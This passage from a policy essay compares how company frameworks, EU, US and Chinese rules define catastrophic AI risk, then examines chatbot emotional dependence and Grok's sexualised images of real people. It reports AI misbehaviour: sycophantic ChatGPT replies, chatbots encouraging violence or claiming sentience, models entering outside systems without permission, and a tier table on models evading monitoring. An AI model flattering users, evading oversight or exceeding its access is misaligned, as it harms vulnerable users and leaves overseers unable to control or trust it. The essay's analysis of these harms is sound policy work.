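OpenAI's five tests also include speed and irreversibility, and a harm that is both slow and reversible can't qualify for its main list. In the European procedure, they are only factors to weigh. OpenAI also requires a tracked risk to be measurable. The European list can include a risk that has no good test, because under one of the code's recitals the precautionary principle is particularly important where scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment.

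The weakness is that the company carries out the second step itself. METR's template is meant to limit this discretion by having the company publish its reasons for including or excluding each risk it considered. The code also leaves much open after a risk has been selected. The template's example of a cyber threshold is a model that succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. METR points out that the code doesn't prescribe any of the template's tiers, and that the suggested safeguards may not be enough.

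OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives an early indication of what the open-ended search produces. It describes a broad process that draws on OpenAI's own research, outside experts and governments, and it lists exactly the four risks that the code names. OpenAI may have considered others and had good reasons to reject them, but the optional part of the code has not yet added anything to the company's public list. The optional examples in the final text also include discrimination, privacy and sexual images made without consent, although the EU has since banned "nudification" apps by amending the AI Act itself.

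### California and New York

California's first attempt, SB 1047, covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as weapons and cyberattacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must also do one of three things:

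- give expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

These are close to the three examples in the US executive order of 2023, though the part about crimes is new. Manipulation isn't mentioned, so it counts only if it leads to one of the three, for example if a model acting alone tricks people out of their money.

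The definition has limits beyond its thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If a criminal directs a model through every step of a cyberattack, the second item doesn't clearly apply, because a human is overseeing the conduct. The company frameworks were written largely with such people in mind. The harm must also come from a single incident, so a model that helped with a thousand unrelated frauds of $2 million each would contribute to $2 billion in losses without meeting the definition. The Hugging Face break-in resembles an unsupervised cyberattack, but no reported damage from it comes near either threshold.

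New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The act covered harm from CBRN weapons, or from serious crimes committed by a model without meaningful human intervention, that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in damage. It would also have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law and removed this prohibition.

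The bars in these laws are far below the one OpenAI wrote for itself.

| Document | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed (June 2025) | At least 100 killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| California, SB 53 (September 2025) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
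| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) | More than 50 killed | More than $1 billion |
| EU code (July 2025) | No number | No number |
| Anthropic, policy 3.4 (July 2026) | No number; "existential threats" or similar | No number |

California's dollar threshold is at least a hundred times lower than OpenAI's own. In its document for regulators, OpenAI uses California's figures but refers only to "fatalities", although the law also counts serious injuries. An attack that seriously injured 200 people and killed nobody would meet California's threshold but not the one in OpenAI's document. OpenAI gives the figures only as an example of severe harm, so it may not have meant to exclude injuries.

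California's lower threshold for harm hasn't produced a longer list, because the law also restricts how the harm must come about. A risk outside the three items isn't covered, even if it could kill thousands of people.

Williams and Freund write that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. This is clearly true of the laws' form. SB 53 requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds, but it doesn't specify what the thresholds should be. California can fine developers up to $1 million for a violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, arguing that it would require what leading companies already did. However, legislators set the severity bars far below any that the companies had published.

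### A Chinese list without a severity bar

In September 2025, Chinese cybersecurity bodies published the second version of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. It shares several entries with the Western lists, including cyberattacks, loss of control, and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also adds missiles to the weapons entry.

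The framework also covers discrimination, job disruption, emotional dependence on humanlike chatbots, and "information cocoons", in which recommendation systems show people only what they already like or believe. It grades risks by where a system is used, how capable it is and how many people it reaches, and it sets no minimum number of potential deaths for a risk to be included. This makes it easier to include a mild harm that affects millions.

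This breadth resembles DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy more than any current company framework. The framework also has a similar limitation, because it is guidance that matches risks with countermeasures and sets no capability threshold at which a company must stop. But it shows that a government can cover weapons and social harms in the same document, so the separation American policy made in October 2023 was a choice about how to organise the subject.

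### Why Anthropic and OpenAI have two lists

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* that covers cyber offence, CBRN weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Two months later, Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons and all references to cyber operations from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It gave no reason, but the order of events suggests that it removed these risks because the framework already covered them.

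Anthropic says in version 3.4 of its policy that it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face". In a footnote, it declines to adopt the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53 or any other law and leaves such definitions to its compliance documents.

This is a reasonable way to keep a policy readable, but it changes what a reader can infer. The lack of a cyber entry in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* means that cyber isn't among the thresholds behind the industry-wide recommendations Anthropic makes there, but it no longer means that Anthropic has no formal process for cyber risk.

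OpenAI's two documents overlap more. Both define the highest level of cyber capability in nearly the same words, but they attach different consequences to it. In the *Preparedness Framework*, a model at this level triggers the halt in development described earlier. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it won't deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, and that it may approve further development and internal use if the risk is acceptable.

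The difference could matter in court. OpenAI names the *Frontier Governance Framework* as the framework that California's law requires it to have, so its legal duty to follow its published framework seems to apply to the milder of the two documents. If OpenAI broke the halt rule in the *Preparedness Framework*, the state might still be able to accuse it of making misleading statements, but that would be a separate claim from failing to follow its required framework.

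A law that punishes a company for breaking its own framework gives the company a reason to write a vague one, since specific promises are easier to break. OpenAI keeps some of its strictest commitments outside the document that the law most directly enforces. It puts them in the *Preparedness Framework*, which it says is for practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Nothing in the public record shows that OpenAI separated the documents to avoid liability.

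### What OpenAI requires for manipulation and loss of control

The European code made both harmful manipulation and loss of control compulsory entries. They receive very different treatment in OpenAI's framework.

The specific requirements for manipulation are minimal. OpenAI has to include the risk in its general assessment, watch for incidents and keep working on a method, but it has set no tiers. OpenAI's definition is also narrower than the European one. According to METR's restatement, the code covers the distortion of "behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. OpenAI refers only to behaviour and focuses mainly on coordinated campaigns. A model that manipulated a single head of government would fit the European definition better than OpenAI's.

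The lack of tiers also seems to conflict with the code, which requires measurable tiers for each of its four named risks and allows other criteria only for risks that a company has identified itself. OpenAI's document is a public summary of the framework it uses for European purposes, so the full version may contain more. On the public evidence, though, the law led OpenAI to put manipulation back on its list but not to set a threshold for it. The same is true of nuclear and radiological weapons, which are part of the document's CBRN category, but its upper tiers describe only chemical and biological threats.

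Loss of control has three tiers, which combine how well a model works with how well it can hide what it is doing:

| Tier | Ability to do the work | Ability to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks reliably, but below the level of human experts | Deceives only in narrow situations, when strongly prompted |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evades many kinds of test, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
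| 3 | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Is so stealthy that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control |

The framework doesn't explain how OpenAI would classify a model that is at tier 3 for work and tier 1 for deception. The top tier is also hard to test for. A model reaches it when testers can no longer tell from monitoring whether the model is evading control, so they will have less direct evidence if the model is better at hiding. OpenAI's practice of assuming that a model has crossed a threshold when the company can't rule this out would help here, if the company applied it strictly.

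None of these tiers has its own set of safeguards. OpenAI promises to match its protections to a model's abilities and use, and calls all the tiers exploratory except those for self-improvement. The framework applies to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. Two months after OpenAI published the framework, unreleased models got around the restrictions on an internal test.

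### The American accord of September 2026

Three companies' reports that models had reached outside systems during tests influenced the next list. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX.

According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats among the risks to watch. The companies also agreed to ensure that models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team is to check these controls, an outside auditor to assess them, and an independent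 board committee to oversee the work.

Unlike the White House commitments of July 2023, the list omits bias and discrimination, radiological risks, and self-replication as a separate entry. It adds unintended access to other systems. In 2023 the worry about models acting on their own rested on one test that GPT-4 had failed. By September 2026, Mascellino notes, Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. Past incidents seem to have influenced the choice of this entry, at least, more than forecasts did.

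The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 3 December the companies agreed that by the end of 2026 each would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

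The companies also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the controls should monitor alignment in "critical areas" and prevent models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. Because the standards are internal, six companies could each meet the deadline with a different set. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and the accord leaves open writing them into law later.

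## Emotional dependence on chatbots

Almost none of the lists and laws described so far cover emotional dependence on chatbots, though China's framework of September 2025 does. People are emotionally dependent on a chatbot when they rely on it for comfort or approval so heavily that their relationships, health or obligations suffer. One likely contributor is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is untruthful or against their interests. In April 2025, the same month it dropped persuasion from its main list, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days.

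### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI keeps adjusting its models after release. It released GPT-4o in May 2024 and had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness by April 2025. In the last stage of training for such an update, the model writes replies, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

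OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in April the company combined several adjustments meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresh data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each adjustment had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new signal probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them.

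The automated tests before release looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than these few testers' impressions and released the model.

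The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

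OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, even though its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, which was not the problem in this case. Some of the company's researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

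OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when it can't measure them perfectly and the A/B tests look good. Weeks earlier, it had required that a capability be measurable to go on its list of dangerous capabilities.

### How many people are affected

OpenAI already had evidence that some users were becoming dependent. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reported two studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In the first, automated classifiers searched more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as signs of loneliness or affection, and no person read the conversations. The researchers looked most closely at about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most rarely or never showed a given cue, but a few showed it in more than half of their conversations.

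For the second study, a randomised trial, researchers recruited 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed it. They assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and varied what people were asked to talk about. The heaviest users became more emotionally dependent and socialised less. Among people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, those with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those with text, although the researchers had expected voice to encourage more emotional use.

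The trial can't show that heavy use causes dependence, because participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the minimum, and lonely people may use it more. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show why participants on average became both less lonely and less sociable over the month. Its most useful result may be how unevenly the effects were spread. If a small group of heavy users suffers most of the harm, the average reaction in an A/B test will show very little of it.

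OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the percentage of users who show signs of serious trouble in a given week. The newsletter Platformer converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
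| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Small detection errors can badly distort these estimates because the signs are so rare. A detector that wrongly flagged only one user in 2,000 would be excellent for most purposes, but among 800 million people it would produce 400,000 false alarms, enough to account for most of the first row. OpenAI warns about this problem and says its estimates may change significantly. The figures also don't show how many of these people would have been in the same state without ChatGPT, since any population of that size includes many people who are suicidal or psychotic.

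OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65 to 80%, depending on the problem. In difficult conversations, clinicians found 39 to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, so even experts often differ about what a chatbot should say to someone in distress.

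### Delusions and long conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages had markers of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest or friendship. About one in three times that a user admitted to thinking about violence, the chatbot responded with encouragement.

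The researchers chose these people because something had gone wrong, so the logs can't show how common such conversations are. It is also hard to tell from the logs whether a chatbot caused a delusion or strengthened one the user already had.

Most of the chatbot messages came from GPT-4o. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other models do better. It took 589 excerpts from the logs of 18 users and had each model write the next reply at many points. A second AI model judged whether each reply showed any of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic feelings. The table compares GPT-4o with GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model.

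| Type of behaviour | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Promoting delusions | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Claiming a personal bond | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Facilitating harm | 6.7% | under 1% |

This is substantial progress, though GPT-5.4's sycophancy only returned to about the level of GPT-4 Turbo, which predates GPT-4o. Other companies' models also showed these behaviours, and newer or larger models weren't consistently better. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 claimed a personal bond in 27.0% of replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

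Longer conversations made several behaviours worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the excerpts, the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. OpenAI had reported in October 2025 that its latest models were over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. The two results may be compatible, because a model's score depends heavily on who defines a good reply, and a reply can comply with OpenAI's guidelines without actively discouraging self-harm.

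The DelusionEval percentages don't measure rates in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately picked harmful excerpts. The excerpts also include the original chatbot's replies, so a newer model had to continue a conversation that an older one had already steered in a harmful direction. The newer model might have kept the conversation from reaching that point.

There is less evidence on dependence without delusions. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, describes participants who increasingly turned to the companions for reassurance and help with personal problems. Some felt worse for doing so. One was sad about "venting to an AI because it feels like I have no one else". Such accounts show how dependence can develop, but not how often it does.

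### The lawsuits

The rollback of April 2025 didn't remove the version of GPT-4o at issue in most of the early lawsuits. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April, two weeks before the sycophantic update. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that GPT-4o made their son psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Their lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), call it the first wrongful-death case against the company.

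Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). Parents had also sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, and Google, which had rehired Character.AI's founders. In January 2026 both companies agreed in principle to settle several of these cases, as reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026).

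Later that month a San Francisco judge grouped 13 cases against OpenAI into a coordinated proceeding, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest concerns a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, six months after OpenAI announced its improvements. His family alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and didn't end the conversation when he asked whether he should kill himself.

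A central question in the San Francisco cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service and that strict liability therefore doesn't apply. The families reply that OpenAI's design choices put emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and that these choices are defects.

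The families will also have to show that the chatbot contributed to each death, which is difficult when a person was already unwell. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asks people to reserve judgement on the grounds that the first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. A federal judge let a separate suit over a murder-suicide continue in April 2026, but the reported ruling was about whether the family could bring two lawsuits, not about what ChatGPT had done.

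State governments have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight more states on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, especially for children. They point to sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to build dependency. They also cite the Hugging Face break-in. Consumer law thus lets a state include emotional dependence, which the lists leave out, in the same complaint as a listed danger like hacking.

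### Why the lists missed it

Earlier taxonomies had nearly named this harm. DeepMind's covered misplaced trust in humanlike chatbots, and OpenAI's risk areas for GPT-4 included overreliance. The companies overlooked the harm, at least as a reason to hold back a release, when they moved from broad taxonomies to short lists of catastrophic risks.

Sycophancy is a tendency, so it fit poorly on lists of abilities. Any good chatbot can flatter people if asked. The April update changed how often GPT-4o flattered people without being asked, and a test of the model's best performance wouldn't have detected that change. Removing the model's refusals for the test wouldn't have helped either, because users weren't trying to get past refusals.

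The harm also reaches people one at a time, so separate suicides can't add up to a catastrophe under California's single-incident rule. OpenAI's severity test requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, with no stated requirement that they happen together. About 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal intent in their conversations with ChatGPT. If the chatbot's replies caused the deaths of one in 500 of them, 2,400 people would die.

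Nobody knows the real figure, and chatbots could even save lives overall. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a therapy chatbot significantly reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders, compared with people on a waiting list. So it is unclear whether emotional dependence meets OpenAI's severity test. It more clearly fails the requirement that a harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. A death is irreversible, but the company can retrain or withdraw a harmful model, as it did in April 2025.

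Finally, this harm comes from behavior that users reward. Hardly any customers want a chatbot that helps with nerve gas, so a company loses little by preventing it. But many people enjoy agreement and affection, at least at the time, and give them a thumbs-up. The feedback a company usually relies on to judge whether its product is improving can therefore be misleading.

The difficulty of measuring emotional dependence is a weaker explanation for its omission from the lists, because OpenAI had classifiers for it before the April update and built formal tests within six months of deciding that the problem mattered.

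### Where it was taken up instead

OpenAI said in May 2025 that it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. In September it introduced parental controls, which can notify parents if their teenager may be in distress. In October it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. Character.AI announced it would end open-ended roleplay for users under 18.

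Lawmakers concentrated on children as well. The US Congress held five hearings in 2025 that covered chatbots and mental health, and 42 state attorneys general demanded in December that AI companies add safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". California also passed Senate Bill 243 that year, which requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours that they are talking to an AI. People harmed by a violation can sue.

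None of this changed the lists of catastrophic capabilities. Even the manipulation entry that OpenAI wrote for regulators in 2026 is aimed at coordinated campaigns, not at a chatbot that flatters its users. However, OpenAI has developed a way for ChatGPT to recognise a risk of self-harm or violence that only becomes clear over time, and says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

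### Whether it belongs on the lists

There is a good case for keeping emotional dependence off the lists. The frameworks are meant to catch new abilities in new models. OpenAI checks for abilities such as cyberattack when a model might be at the frontier. The April update changed the personality of a model that was almost a year old, so OpenAI might not have tested it for sycophancy even if sycophancy had been on the list. Sycophancy can get better or worse with each update, so it suits routine tests on every update. One of the main protections that a threshold triggers is securing the model's weights against theft, which would not help a lonely user.

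The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 also suggests that a company can make progress on a problem without putting it on its list of dangerous capabilities. But much of that progress came after deaths, lawsuits and bad publicity, and the uneven results in *DelusionEval* suggest that the industry can't rely on such progress.

OpenAI's decision to launch the April update is the best argument for setting a threshold in advance. The company's own testers had given a warning, but it launched the update because the numbers from users were encouraging. A threshold is supposed to help in this situation, when a release looks popular and the evidence against it is vague. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over bad behaviour, but in its 2025 announcements it gave no score at which it would do so. It also made the promise outside the framework that California's law requires it to follow,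 so an outsider would have trouble showing that the company had broken the promise.

A company could fix this without calling emotional dependence a catastrophe. It could publish a maximum rate at which a model may endorse delusions or fail to discourage self-harm in long conversations, and hold back any update that exceeds it. People would argue about the measurements, as the clinicians did, but the companies already set thresholds for "significant" help with a biological weapon even though people argue about what counts as significant.

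## Sexualised images of real people

The companies had known about sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images and videos of real people naked or having sex) for years before they wrote their first lists of dangerous capabilities. They left deepfakes off those lists and covered them in the rules on what their products may generate.

### A familiar harm

The word "deepfake" comes from the name of a Reddit user who in late 2017 began posting pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses. Reddit banned the forum for such videos a few months later. In June 2019 an app called DeepNude let anyone turn a photo of a clothed woman into a fake nude. Its maker withdrew it within days, but copies kept circulating. The company Deeptrace counted almost 15,000 deepfake videos online that year and found that 96% were pornographic.

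The pattern has barely changed. Up to 95% of deepfakes online are pornography made without consent, and 99% of deepfake pornography targets women, according to Kitson (2026) in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. These percentages don't measure how many people are affected, but Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) provide a better measure for one group in *Targeted and Ignored*. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 of them, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. Many of the matches were indirect, such as a link to a "nudification" app (one that makes fake nudes from ordinary photos) beside a politician's portrait. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online.

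Companies that made image generators had rules on sexualised images of real people before any of them had a safety framework. When OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in 2022, it had removed the most explicit pictures from the training data, and at first it didn't let users upload realistic faces. But that year another company released Stable Diffusion, an image model that people could download and retrain to make whatever they liked.

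### What Grok allowed

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network X. Users can give it instructions in a public reply, and it posts the result publicly. On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature for altering real photos, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users soon replied to photos of women and children with requests such as "put her in a bikini". DeepNude users had to find the app and spread the pictures themselves, but Grok made and published the picture in one step. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that Musk joined in at first, reposting bikini pictures of himself and others, including Bill Gates.

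The most detailed estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days. CCDH classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, with the help of AI, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That is 65% of the sample, which suggests about 3 million sexualised images in all. About 0.5% of the sample seemed to show sexualised children, which suggests about 23,000 such images in all.

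The *New York Times* made its own estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*), and CCDH's data supported the same minimum. The headline figures of 1.8 million and 3 million don't conflict, because the larger one also includes men and children.

The sample was so large that chance could change the 65% by less than one percentage point. The figure for children rests on only about 100 images, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Deciding whether an image is sexualised, or whether a person in it is under age, is a more serious source of uncertainty. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH also didn't assess whether people had agreed to the edits. Some users altered pictures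 of themselves, and some victims appeared in many images, so nobody knows how many people Grok's users harmed.

On 9 January X limited the feature to paying users, so fewer people could make such images, but Grok still made them. On 14 January X added technical restrictions on undressing real people and blocked the feature in places where such images are illegal. The separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people after that.

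### How governments responded

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X, and California's attorney general opened one into xAI. Sixty-one privacy authorities issued a joint statement on AI-generated images of identifiable people, according to Zero Day Diary's *EDPB backs global privacy statement on AI-generated imagery* (2026).

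The UK and the US now also require platforms to remove fake intimate images within 48 hours, while the EU has no fixed deadline, as Shultz and colleagues point out. A deadline helps a woman who has already found a picture of herself, but it does less to stop other people from saving and reposting it during the first two days.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks from their services. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that X had published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". The Commission had not reached a decision by early December 2026, eleven months after the episode.

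### What xAI's framework covered

xAI had a safety framework throughout. In August, xAI (2025) published a version with two main categories, malicious use and loss of control. Under malicious use, it focused on requests that could contribute to more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism.

On 30 December, the day after the photo feature appeared, xAI (2025) updated the framework to comply with California's new law. The update kept the two categories and adopted the law's lower severity bar. The framework describes filters for questions about weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism, and limits how often a model may answer restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It doesn't mention sexual images. xAI's basic policy of refusing clearly criminal requests that could severely harm others might cover the worst of them, but the framework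 has no test or threshold for such requests.

In the same document, xAI describes Grok's presence on X as a safety advantage, because the company can watch how the public uses the model and respond rapidly to risks "such as the kind contemplated herein". The sexualised images appeared on X, but the framework didn't cover that kind of harm.

Six months later, xAI (2026) replaced the two categories with the four risks that the EU's code of practice makes compulsory. It now says severe harms may affect fundamental rights, and that a serious incident may lead it to reassess a model. Sexual images are still not among the main risks it lists.

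### The EU ban on nudification apps

The EU responded by adding "nudifier" systems to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices, which already included social scoring. In November 2025, before the Grok episode, the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI to simplify the Act and delay some of its requirements. Members of the European Parliament proposed adding the ban to the Omnibus in March 2026, and negotiators agreed to it on 7 May. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the ban to the outrage over Grok. The amendment took effect in July, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

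The ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. It also covers those that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) distinguishes three situations:

- **A system intended for this purpose.** Nobody may put it on the EU market. A company that offers a tool for realistic nude images of real people needs a reliable way to collect proof of their consent.
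- **A general system that can do it.** The ban applies if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards, such as refusal training, filters and abuse detection.
- **A person or organisation that uses a system to make such images.** This is prohibited even if the system itself is lawful and the user has got around its safeguards.

The Act's definition of a "deployer", reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Prohibited AI Practices*, narrows the third rule because it leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate therefore seems to fall outside the ban, though criminal law may apply.

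The ban on intimate images of adults also doesn't cover pictures that reveal no intimate parts. Many of the pictures that caused the outrage, including most that followed the request "put her in a bikini", would probably still be legal under it. Legislators limited the ban because a broader one could have covered clothing apps that show customers how a swimsuit would look on them. CCDH's figure of 3 million is therefore not a count of images the new law would have prevented.

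Violations can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. On the first day of the ban, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October. One day is too short to judge a law, but the ban will be much harder to enforce against small sites run from outside the EU than against xAI. The European Commission has begun with the companies that lead people to these sites and apps. It has asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to stop the apps from spreading, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

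### Why the company lists left it out

OpenAI's five tests for its main list, which xAI never adopted, show which requirements this harm doesn't meet. The harm is plausible because it has already happened. It is measurable because a tester can ask a model to undress people in photos and count how often it complies. Sexualised images of children are an exception, since making them may be a crime even when done to test a model. The harm also seems to be instantaneous or irremediable, because victims suffer at once and nobody can take back a picture that strangers have saved.

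It is less clearly "net new", because DeepNude did much the same thing in 2019, before OpenAI's 2021 baseline. But scale also counts under the test, and no earlier tool had produced millions of images in days and published them to an existing audience.

Severity is the only test that sexualised images of real people clearly fail. OpenAI requires thousands of grave injuries and probably had mass casualties in mind, though one could argue that lasting psychological harm counts. California's law sets a far lower bar, but it covers only harm caused in certain ways, and making sexual images isn't one of them. So sexual images stayed off the lists mainly because of the severity thresholds, and the difficulty of measuring them had little to do with it.

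Everybody had already noticed this risk, and the companies had decided that content rules would deal with it. They needed a way to find out whether those rules worked before a product reached the public. A better search for unknown dangers, such as the one OpenAI promised in 2023, wouldn't have helped.

### How well the content rules worked

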